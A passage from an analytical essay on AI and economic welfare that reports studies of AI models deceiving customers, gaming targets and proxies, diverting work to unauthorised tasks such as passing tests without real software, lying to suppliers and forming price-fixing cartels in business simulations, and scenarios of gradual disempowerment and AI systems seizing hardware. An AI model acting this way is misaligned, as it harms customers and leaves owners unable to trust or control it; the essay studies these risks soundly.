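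The people who left Facebook gained about an hour a day, and spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their well-being, based on answers about happiness, anxiety and similar feelings, improved by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person up about four places in a ranking of 100 people. About 80% agreed that the break had been good for them, and several weeks after it ended the group used the Facebook app 22% less than the comparison group.

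But people put a high price on Facebook. The median user wanted $100 to give it up for four weeks, and a month without it lowered that price by at most 14%. If users had been hooked on something they didn't value, the price should have fallen much further. Allcott and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the survey answers or the prices are the better measure of welfare.

A much larger trial found smaller benefits. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) recruited about 35,000 people before the 2020 election and compared those who left for six weeks with those who left for one. Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. Other apps took up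 most of the time people saved by leaving Facebook and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram. These trials are therefore evidence of only mild regret. They also removed people from a platform while most of their friends stayed on it.

### Products that users would pay to abolish

An app can make life worse for people who don't use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each student would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much each student would need, or would pay, to have all participating students at their university leave, themselves included. To encourage honest answers, they told students that some of these choices could be carried out for real money.

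On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to leave the app while others stayed, but would pay $24 to have everyone leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $6. These answers imply a dollar value that the average user places on four weeks in each of three situations, compared with a campus where nobody has the app.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the app | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody has it, including the student | −24 | −6 |
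| Everybody has it except the student | −79 | −53 |

Once an app is popular, joining it makes sense because it reduces a student's loss from $79 to $24. A standard calculation of consumer surplus (the most a buyer would have paid, minus what they paid) counts the $55 difference as a benefit of TikTok. Like the woman with the silk shirt, the student is relieving a discomfort that the product caused.

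The students placed a high value on map apps even when everyone would lose them together, so they weren't simply hostile to technology. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later policy brief, Bursztyn and colleagues report that of the users who wished everyone would leave, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram stayed mainly because they feared missing out.

Users disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. About 60% of TikTok users would pay to have everyone leave for a month, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Some people may want a shared break without wanting the app to disappear. Many people also declined to take part after starting the survey, so the results may not hold even for students in general.

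The same thing may happen with status goods. A 2023 draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports a survey in which 44% of people who had bought luxury brands said they would prefer a world without them. Among iPhone owners, 91% said they would rather a new model came out every two years than every year. Respondents had nothing at stake when they answered, so this is weaker evidence than the students' choices.

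Firms can profit from making it unpleasant to go without their products. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show texts to other iPhones in blue and texts to Android phones in green. The colours make some teenagers embarrassed not to own an iPhone, without making the phone any more useful.

### AI models that learn to sell

Hayek relied on competition to stop any one firm from controlling people's wants. But competition can reward firms that mislead their customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small language models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another AI model played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

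The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with comments, as judged by a third AI model.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
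| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, but silicone wasn't in the product description. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate.

The 14% rise in deceptive marketing that El and Zou highlight in their summary is a small absolute increase, from 2.3% to 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches, or about three more in every thousand. In two of the three runs of this check, the rate was the same before and after training. Qwen's false claims also increased, but its sales barely improved, so the false claims may not have been what won customers. With a second simulated audience, Llama's false claims rose more clearly, from 2.4% to 3.6%, but disinformation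 in election messages did not increase on average.

El and Zou also tested the Llama sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This shows that training on a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to real people. It doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them, and nobody spent any money. Outside the experiment, customers can read reviews, return a case that isn't silicone and complain to a regulator, but sellers can train much stronger models on millions of actual purchases.

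Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a 2025 study of political persuasion with almost 77,000 British adults. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Shoppers may be harder to fool for long, because they can often check a claim once the product arrives. Checking is harder for products such as supplements or financial advice, whose quality may stay unclear for years.

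### What workers want automated

Companies can also misjudge what people want by building AI for tasks that workers would rather do themselves. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 of their tasks. Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, mostly to free up time for more valuable work. In many occupations, they preferred an equal partnership with AI to handing over the task completely.

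Shao and colleagues then matched the tasks to start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. About 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers had little desire to automate. The researchers present this as a mismatch, but workers were unenthusiastic about automating roughly half of all the tasks, so start-ups choosing at random would have picked such tasks at least as often.

Other people's wants count as well as workers'. An accountant may enjoy preparing tax returns that clients would rather have software do more cheaply. The survey shows what workers would lose or gain from automation, while sales reflect what employers and customers will pay for, so neither alone shows which tasks are best to automate.

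### Who may overrule a choice

If people's choices don't always show what they want, someone else may claim to know better. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people's real wants are the ones they have on reflection. But when a man plans to spend the evening on his accounts and watches a comedy instead, the plan may have been the mistake. An AI system choosing for him would have to guess whether it was, and could impose its designers' tastes on him in the name of his deeper wishes.

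This danger is smallest when the problem is deception. A rule against false claims doesn't overrule a buyer who wanted a silicone case. When the problem is regret, companies can offer tools that leave the decision to users, such as daily time limits they set themselves. A temporary break can also help people find out what they prefer. Most people in the first Facebook trial went back to Facebook but used it less.

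Nobody can escape a collective trap alone, so solving it usually means restricting some people who are happy as they are. Most of the users in the experiment would pay to have TikTok closed on their campus, but closing it would also take the app away from the other 40%. Bursztyn and colleagues think their results could support taxes or broad restrictions, but see the strongest case for limiting features that make non-users feel left out. For example, a phone company could show all texts in the same colour without making its phones less useful. It is harder to know what to do about a feed of friends' holiday photographs, because the photographs that entertain users also make non-users feel left out.

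## AI agents that pursue a measured target

A social media company that tunes its feed to maximize viewing time can harm the users it wants to please. An AI manager could make the same mistake with any numerical target, whether sales, hours of use or output.

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the human version in 1975. Universities hope for good teaching but promote professors for their research, so professors take time from their students. Such problems are better known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Under this law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Soviet chandeliers are an example, because weight was a fair guide to a factory's production until factories began to aim for it. Kerr's professors are a slightly different case, because their research may be excellent and accurately measured but still take up hours that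 teaching needed.

### What an incomplete target does

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this second kind of neglect must end badly. Their model has four main assumptions:

- People value several things, and more of each is better.
- These things draw on shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- The agent's target, or proxy, counts some of these things and omits at least one.
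- The agent raises the proxy as far as it can, and nobody changes the proxy.

If the process settles down, everything the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the agent could still take more from it. People might find that tolerable, but by the main theorem, the agent eventually pushes their welfare below any given level, provided that an omitted thing can fall far enough. This is true of every incomplete proxy if and only if no change to the world can go on forever while staying both possible and acceptable to people. Diminishing returns are usually enough to meet this condition, because as people get more of something, another unit is worth less and less to them compared with what they give up for it.

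Suppose people have nine units of time to divide among making food, making furniture and resting. They value each activity at the square root of the time spent on it, and welfare is the sum of the three values. An AI manager must maximise the value of food and furniture.

| Food | Furniture | Free time | Manager's score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
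| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The manager improves people's lives at first, then continues past the best division of three units each. Its score rises throughout. Welfare drops below its starting level only when free time falls under about 0.2 units, so an owner who checked shortly before the end would still find people better off than at the start.

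The loss in this example is limited because free time can't fall below zero. People who started with a quarter of a unit each of food and furniture, and a welfare of 3.92, would even gain from a manager that left them no free time. The theorem guarantees harm only if the potential loss is worse, such as exhaustion that eventually outweighs any amount of furniture.

Technical progress can also hide the problem. If AI tripled what people make in a unit of time, the same manager would leave them no free time but still raise welfare to 7.35, higher than any level possible before. The best division of time would raise it to 7.94 and leave people about 1.3 units of free time. An economy could therefore pursue an incomplete target for a long time while people's lives improved, though less than they could have.

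Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but well-being is very hard to measure. In their simulation, optimizing a proxy made of any two of the four raises total value for a while and then lowers it below its starting level.

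A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding the means as well as the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a means can lead an agent to give up the end. Suppose a feast is worth 100 points and refilling the larder afterwards takes about 100 days, so holding feasts earns about 1 point a day. If the agent also gets 5 points for every day the larder is full, it does best by never serving the food. An AI manager with a small bonus for productive capacity could likewise keep building machines and never use them to make goods for consumers.

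### Two remedies and their limits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an agent does no harm if it leaves everything outside its target unchanged, but such an agent may also do little good. For example, starting from (1, 1, 7), a manager that must not change free time can only reallocate the other two units, which people have already divided in the best way. The rule also requires the agent to protect many things that nobody has listed.

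Their other remedy is to keep changing the target. At (1, 1, 7), another unit of food or furniture adds value at a rate of 0.50 and another unit of rest at 0.19, so the manager should aim for goods. At (3, 3, 3), all three rates are 0.29, and the owner should tell the manager to stop. This works only if people know what they currently value most relative to the resources it takes, react before the agent has changed the world much, and keep the power to give new instructions, and if the agent wastes nothing. If an agent would wreck something its target omits for a tiny gain in its score, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

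In theory, combining the remedies eventually reaches the best division. The owner freezes everything except the two things that are most and least valuable at the margin, lets the agent trade one for the other, and then picks a new pair. The assumptions of both methods must hold for this to work.

### AI shoppers and prices

Markets constantly update firms' targets because prices change when people buy different things. This works less well if AI systems do the buying and misread what the people they buy for want. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect some misreading because nobody can spell out their preferences over everything they might buy.

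They distinguish two kinds of harm: a person can get the wrong goods at the going prices, as if by their own mistake, or prices can stop reflecting what people want. Suppose some AI shoppers buy tea for coffee drinkers and just as many buy coffee for tea drinkers. A few people get the wrong drink, but total sales of each don't change and farmers still grow the right amounts. But if most people use the same AI model and it overrates coffee, the price of coffee rises and farmers dig up their tea. Every firm in the chain earns an honest profit, and the national accounts record the coffee at its market price.

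According to Hadfield and Koh, prices stay accurate if each buyer is small and AI shoppers' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. The assumption about mistakes is doubtful when a handful of models serve millions of people, or when sellers learn to manipulate those models. But in a 2024 model by Dai and Koh, which Hadfield and Koh cite, AI shoppers' mistakes change demand in a way that leads sellers to lower their prices, which can leave buyers better off overall despite the mistakes.

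### When prices restrain AI agents

AI systems inside firms may also pursue something other than what the owner asked for. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether competition would keep them in check. In the model, each firm owns some AI capacity, and an AI agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without writing the software its owner wanted. The agent gives weight to both the firm's profit and its score on the task:

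agent's objective = share of profit that survives × profit + score from the unauthorised task

When agents everywhere divert capacity, useful AI work becomes scarce, so each remaining unit is worth more. Firms also need fewer workers to work alongside it, so wages fall, which makes useful AI work even more profitable. With the numbers in Pinter's main illustration, diverting half of all capacity raises the marginal value of useful work by 59% at unchanged wages and by 74% once wages have fallen by 13%. Because the agents care somewhat about profit, this increase draws them back to useful work, though part of it comes from paying workers less. If the agents care little enough about the score, they may not divert anything.

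Agents have less reason to limit diversion when they share the risk of a disaster. Pinter assumes that diversion makes a common disaster more likely, for instance because an agent damages other firms' systems. A disaster destroys income but not the agent's score, so the more likely a disaster seems, the less an agent gains from useful work and the more it diverts. Expectations of disaster can therefore be self-fulfilling. Output would be 1 with no diversion, and a disaster destroys 99% of it.

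| | Agents expect little diversion | Agents expect a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Output before any disaster | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Chance of disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Expected consumption | 0.86 | 0.01 |

The two columns describe the same economy with the same technology. (A third outcome, with 35% diverted, is unstable.)

Firms in this economy may buy too much AI. An owner who adds capacity ignores the extra risk to everyone else, and also that more AI raises wages and so weakens the restraint on all agents. With two industries, the market may instead put too little AI into one of them. If more AI goes into making devices, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which can bring software agents back to useful work. In Pinter's example, this reduces total diversion. A tax on AI capacity would raise welfare in one industry and lower it in the other. If all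 firms spend more on checking the agents, wages rise and undo some of the benefit, but moving money from new capacity to checking can still help.

Pinter asked leading AI models for realistic numbers. Their central answers imply a single outcome with little diversion, but a model's guess about how far AI agents would cheat is weak evidence. The theory also describes a different failure from runaway output, because diversion makes output and consumption fall together. The problem would therefore be visible in the national accounts.

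### AI agents that ran shops and traded for people

An AI agent may lose money because it lacks ability or because it competently pursues a goal nobody wanted. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), from the start-up Andon Labs, separates these possibilities by tracking the capabilities and misbehaviour of AI models that run real vending machines as distinct categories. The report covers seven machines and more than $14,000 in sales.

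The AI model that ran the office shop in Project Vend was mostly bad at the job. Anthropic reports that it passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. The discounts are harder to classify as incompetence, because Anthropic suspects that the model gave in to customers because its training had rewarded helpfulness. If so, it was pursuing an old target, pleasing whoever was asking, at the expense of the new one.

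In the second phase, Anthropic added an AI chief executive that set goals such as selling 100 items in a week. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount costs only part of it. This resembles Goodhart's law, though it may just reflect the shopkeeper's eagerness to please. The chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused.

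Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. According to TechFeed, the model starts with $500 and is scored on its final bank balance, so honesty and customer service raise its score only if they bring in money. Claude Opus 5 set a record in July 2026 with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

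TechRepublic connects this conduct to the record, but TechFeed places it in a separate contest between rival models. Opus 5 came second in that contest, earning about $7,000 while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned $7,400. The record is therefore poor evidence that cheating increases earnings.

Other models behaved similarly. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a better-behaved model that still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and earned less. Its better behaviour may not be why it earned less, because it also did worse on an unrelated test. These agents understood the target and pursued it well, but the target did not measure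 what they sacrificed, and the simulations had no real customers or regulators to object.

AI agents have also traded on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each and then bought and sold their belongings without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent judged his taste correctly but bought him the same snowboard he already owned, missing that he didn't need a second.

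In parallel trial runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model to trade for them. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had each model once preferred the weaker one's deals. Updating the target can only work as a remedy if people notice that the agent is serving them badly.

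In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which AI agents represented both invented customers ordering meals and up to 300 restaurants. A customer gained only if the order included every dish and amenity they had asked for, and gained more if the price was low. Some models came close to the best possible result when the software showed them the three best matches. Showing the agents 100 search results instead of 3 cut customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

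Every model also favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. A restaurant in this market would profit more from replying faster than from serving better food. Some weaker models sent all their payments to restaurants that had hidden fake instructions in their descriptions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every trick. Bansal and colleagues attributed the losses to mistakes, since the agents had no goals that conflicted with their customers'. But the mistakes were all biased in the same direction, which Hadfield and Koh's condition rules out. Poor performance can therefore also shift production away from what people want if enough agents share the same fault. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be less likely to accept the first offer.

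### Profit as an incomplete target

A firm that maximises profit fits much of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's description. It uses resources that people value for other purposes, and its accounts omit some of what they care about. But profit leaves out less than a simple production target does, because prices reflect many of the things people want. If the maker of food and furniture had to pay people what their free time was worth to them, it would stop producing at three units of each. The theorem applies to what firms don't pay for, such as the fumes from a car or a customer's regret.

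Governments already use a version of the second remedy when they tax the fumes or require refunds, because both change what is profitable. But they usually act after the damage appears, and new laws can take years. The remedy works only while lawmakers can respond faster than firms change the world, and AI managers could help firms change it much faster.

AI could also remove some restraint inside firms. A human employee may refuse to lie to a supplier or report a cartel to the authorities. Whether an AI employee would do the same depends on its training, and the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 suggests this can change from one model to the next. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence of the same effect at German petrol stations after 2017. Firms that keep prices high in this way profit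 by selling less, as a monopoly does, so an AI manager that neglects what people want does not necessarily raise output.

Better control of AI agents would solve only part of this problem. It would fix the mismatch in Pinter's model between what owners want and what their agents do. But an obedient agent would still ignore refunds if its owner cared only about the bank balance. AI could also make targets more complete. At almost no cost, a shop's AI system could ask every customer, a month after a purchase, whether they were glad they had made it. The shop would have a reason to act on the answers if regretful customers stopped coming back, or if the law required it to compensate them.

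## When machines earn and spend

If AI systems earned money and decided how to spend it, firms could lose most of their human customers and still grow. Weak consumer spending would no longer hold production back, because AI systems would replace workers as buyers. This fear is part of the wider argument about gradual disempowerment, which also covers the state and culture and doesn't assume that any AI system rebels.

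### The gradual disempowerment argument

The best-known version comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The economic part of their argument has four premises.

- Economies serve people partly because they need people's labour. Markets have no built-in ethics, and they sustain human trafficking as readily as bakeries.
- Wages give people purchasing power, so what they buy steers production.
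- AI could do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people, and income would then stop flowing mainly to workers.
- Firms and countries that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't.

A cup of coffee illustrates the first two premises. Farmers, dockers and baristas supply it because they want wages, and customers can pay for it because they earn wages too. If machines did all these jobs, the baristas could no longer strike and the customers might have no income.

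Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons for the fourth premise. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computers, while a person takes years to train. Employers owe minimum wages and payroll taxes for staff but few similar costs for software. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which would make automation more necessary. In *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours imagines a company whose share price collapses after its board overrules its AI adviser. The organisation also says it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are.

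The first premise is hard to test because nobody has seen an economy that doesn't need human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Progress could be interrupted, for instance, if automation stalled for lack of consumers, as in the BIS's demand bottleneck. The argument also requires somebody or something else to gain any purchasing power that people lose, since otherwise the result is a slump.

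### Richer people with a smaller share

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people stay rich or grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the second, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks prosperous.

Suppose output starts at 100, people consume 70 of it, and the population stays the same. After inflation, people's spending grows by 2% a year and output by 10%.

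| Year | People's spending | All other spending | Output | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |
| 10 | 85 | 174 | 259 | 33% |
| 20 | 104 | 569 | 673 | 15% |
| 30 | 127 | 1,618 | 1,745 | 7% |

After 30 years, people buy 81% more than at the start, but their share of output has fallen from 70% to 7%, halving about every nine years. All other spending has to grow by 29% in the first year and by 14% a year on average.

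We can't tell from these figures alone whether people have lost control. If people own the machines and chose to reinvest the 1,618 units, they are just saving very patiently. If AI systems made that choice and nobody could stop them, people have lost control of more than nine-tenths of the economy. Measured by consumption, their welfare has still improved every year, but Kulveit and colleagues would still call the outcome an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most of its resources to ends it had chosen.

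### The ascended economy and the production web

The blogger Scott Alexander told an earlier version of this story in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). A company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with software and robots, each time to raise profits. An automated investment fund then buys the company, which eventually makes batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Alexander also describes a smaller loop, in which a steel company and a maker of mining robots sell only to each other, much like Tugan-Baranovsky's coal and iron.

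Alexander raised the main objections himself. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones had to sell to those companies, and so on, so a closed loop could form only by accident or because somebody rich paid for it. People would also remain the "stockholders of last resort". He thought human purposes could still disappear if a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from the nearest consumer, and each wanted something slightly different from what the layer below it needed. The mine might then serve nobody. But a supplier whose product is slightly wrong loses sales to one whose product is right, so these errors need not add up.

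The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a more detailed path, the "production web", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In this scenario, companies hand management to AI because rivals that do so are faster. The most automated ones, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other and eventually need nothing from anyone else. People get plenty of cheap goods at first, so regulators can't show any harm. Later the companies no longer need to keep people content, and they use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

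Critch tells three versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs first in one, engineers in another, and in the third the banks automate to keep up. All three end the same way because the pressure to produce faster doesn't depend on who gives in to it first. He concludes that making each AI system safe may not be enough, and that societies may also need to reduce the pressure.

Critch's companies try to maximise production, but shareholders want dividends, and he doesn't fully explain why AI managers would stop paying them. Perhaps boards would let an AI chief executive act without consulting them, because meetings slow a company down. But a chief executive that won't hand back the company's assets when the board asks for them has already failed the company's owners. The production web scenario therefore requires AI managers with the wrong goal, or owners who can't take back control. Competition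 makes both more likely, but isn't enough to produce the scenario.

### Who could replace human consumers

Four kinds of buyer could account for the 1,618 units of other spending in the table.

A few rich owners might do most of the spending. They might build rockets or private cities, or, in Alexander's example, order glacier water from Pluto because they can't think of anything better to buy. Machines would do the work, but production would still serve the wants of a tiny minority of people. The reply that owners want to consume, and so won't let machines produce for nobody, works well here, but it doesn't show that people who own nothing would get what they want.

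Rival states could also do the spending. Suppose that two countries each produce 100 and spend 40 on AI-run armed forces. If both cut this to 10, neither gains an advantage and each can consume 30 more. If only one cuts, the other can threaten it, so both keep spending. States can keep this up for longer than firms can, because they can raise taxes. Kulveit and colleagues quote a study of competition between states, which found that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Nobody gets what they want, even though people make every decision. Secure property and owners' taste for consumption don't solve this problem, but a treaty could. It would be easier to negotiate because only a few countries lead in AI, though each would have to be able to check on the others.

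AI agents acting for human owners might make most purchases. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, a 2025 essay, argues that AI's purchases could replace human consumption and sustain growth. It argues that human consumers have mattered mainly because they also produce new ideas, so once AI produced the ideas, companies could profit by selling to each other. The usual reply is that an agent's purchases for its owner are inputs. Suppose a company's AI translator uses $40 of electricity to produce translations that households buy for $100. Only the $100 counts towards GDP. The company's owners get what is left after costs and decide how to use it.

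If the law instead treats the translator as a person who earns a wage of 40 and spends it on electricity, the electricity counts as consumption and GDP rises to 140, although the work has not changed. A boom in AI "consumption" could therefore be partly an accounting change. The reply about inputs is sound as long as owners can collect the profits. It becomes weaker if they stop monitoring their agents and let them reinvest everything by default.

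AI systems might also control income themselves, either because companies give them that power or because the systems take it. The law generally doesn't let an AI system own property today, but a system that held digital money, or paid people to sign on its behalf, could control assets without legally owning them. Machines are the final buyers only in this case. The replies that worked in the cases of rich owners and faithful agents fail here because no human owner ultimately collects the profits.

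### A model of people and AI side by side

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes this last case in a model of production. The paper defines transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In the model, output needs both hardware (machines, robots and computers) and instructions, which people or AI can supply, and neither is much use without the other.

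While some essential tasks still need people, human work stays scarce and well paid. Once AI can do them all, instructions become abundant, because firms can copy AI onto whatever hardware they have. Hardware then limits growth, and its share of income rises towards 100%. Before taxes and benefits, what people earn comes down to:

people's income = people's share of hardware × total output

Growiec and colleagues then consider a "dual human–TAI economy", in which AI systems keep their own earnings and buy hardware with them. The AI systems respect human property, but the part of the economy they own grows much faster than the human part and accounts for all of the acceleration in growth. People's share of hardware tends towards zero. Inequality among people may rise at first and then fall, so a government that tracked only that inequality could miss this decline. The effect on the income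 of a country's people is the same as if foreigners had bought the machines.

The model assumes this outcome rather than explaining it. The human part of the dual economy stagnates because people run their hardware themselves, using AI at most as a tool. If they could hire the most capable AI to run it, they would earn the same return as the AI systems and fall behind only by consuming more.

That would be slow. In the automated economy from the discussion of investment, capital produces 20% of its value each year and 5% of it wears out. An AI-run fund that starts with 0.1% of the capital and reinvests everything grows by 15% a year. If human owners consume half of what their capital produces, the fund owns half of all capital after 76 years. If they consume only a tenth, it takes nearly 400 years. A rapid loss of control therefore requires AI systems to earn much higher returns than people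 can, to receive large assets at the start, or to seize them.

### Competition for land and energy

Secure property rights would protect living standards only if people could still afford what they need. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Other things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, might become very cheap at the same time.

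Suppose a family has an income of 100 and spends half on housing, food and heating and half on things that AI makes 90% cheaper over the next 30 years. Over the same period, its income rises to 181. If housing, food and heating become five times as expensive, the family's old purchases would cost 255, which is more than its income. By this measure, it is worse off if those prices rise more than about 3.5-fold. A family that owns its home and some farmland might gain instead, because it wouldn't have to sell to a data centre and would get a high price if it did. Property rights therefore protect landowners better than tenants.

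However, ownership may not preserve influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families stayed rich, so the example is evidence of relative but not absolute disempowerment.

Data centres are the most visible case of AI competing for resources. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their electricity consumption rose 17% that year, while world electricity demand grew 3%. In November 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is about double the 485 used in 2025, and slightly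 above the 950 the IEA projected earlier in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

The world used 28,200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the agency expects it to use 33,600 in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres' share would therefore rise from 1.7% to 3%, and everyone else would still have about 18% more electricity than in 2025. If data centres' use and total use kept growing at the same rates after 2030, data centres would use half of the world's electricity by the mid-2050s, but the projection gives no reason to expect this.

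So far, people and companies pay for the answers that data centres produce, so the competition for electricity is still among human uses. It can still hurt households on a crowded grid. In research that Growiec and colleagues cite, land and other natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and that share has long been fairly flat. A sustained rise in the share would be a better warning of absolute disempowerment than the growth of data centres, because it would mean that these resources were becoming scarce across the whole economy.

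### Taxing and sharing what machines earn

Voters could respond by taxing machine income and sharing it out. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on this response to defend its proposal for the "A-corp", a new legal entity for AI agents, against the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. It argues that people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that governments could support displaced workers or pay everyone a basic income. It adds that even without A-corps, the returns might go to the few companies that own the technology.

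Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution only moves the problem to government. If citizens depended on payments from the state, and the state depended on taxes from AI, officials would have less reason to listen to citizens and more power over them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares such governments to "rentier states", which depend on oil revenue and neglect their people. It concludes that governments should introduce the tax before they lose the incentive.

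The comparison with oil states is weaker than it looks. The paper wrongly lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Norway also has large oil revenues, and it remains a democracy with generous public services. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its experience supports the advice to act early.

The choice of tax matters too. Growiec and colleagues compare several policies, assuming that AI does all essential work, people remain in control, and the government shares any tax revenue equally.

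| Policy | Long-run effect on inequality |
|---|---|
| Give everyone a stake in capital that they can't sell | Reduces inequality of both ownership and income |
| Tax income from capital, including computers and robots | Reduces inequality of income, but a few people still own the capital |
| Sell permits to build computers and robots | Much the same as a capital tax, but harder to evade |
| Tax land and energy | Probably reduces inequality of income, but less reliably |
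| Tax consumption | Reduces inequality of income by less than a capital tax |
| Tax AI use by the token (a small chunk of text) | None, because hardware eventually earns nearly all income |

The tax that *Position* recommends could therefore help at first and then raise less and less revenue relative to the size of the economy. A consumption tax has a different weakness, since it would not cover whatever AI systems bought for purposes other than human consumption.

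Growiec and colleagues also want any basic income to rise with income from capital. A payment that grew by 2% a year while output grew by 10% would reproduce the shrinking share in the table, even if every payment were made. They expect the owners of capital to lobby for slower increases, which they see as one reason to give people a stake in the capital itself.

Taxes could work well against a few rich owners because other voters outnumber them, although owners can move capital abroad unless governments cooperate. Governments could also tax the profits that AI agents earn for their owners. Taxes don't help much with an arms race, because a country that diverts money from its armed forces to its citizens may fall behind.

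If AI systems control their own income, how much people receive depends largely on whether governments can still tax that income. Suppose that hardware earns the whole output of 1,745 in year 30 and AI systems own 90% of the hardware. People receive about 174 from the 10% they own. A 20% tax on the AI systems' income would raise another 314. Distributing that to people would nearly triple their income without returning any hardware to them. In Growiec and colleagues' most extreme scenario, AI systems seize all the hardware, and people get only what the AI systems choose to give them.

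## Measuring welfare instead of output

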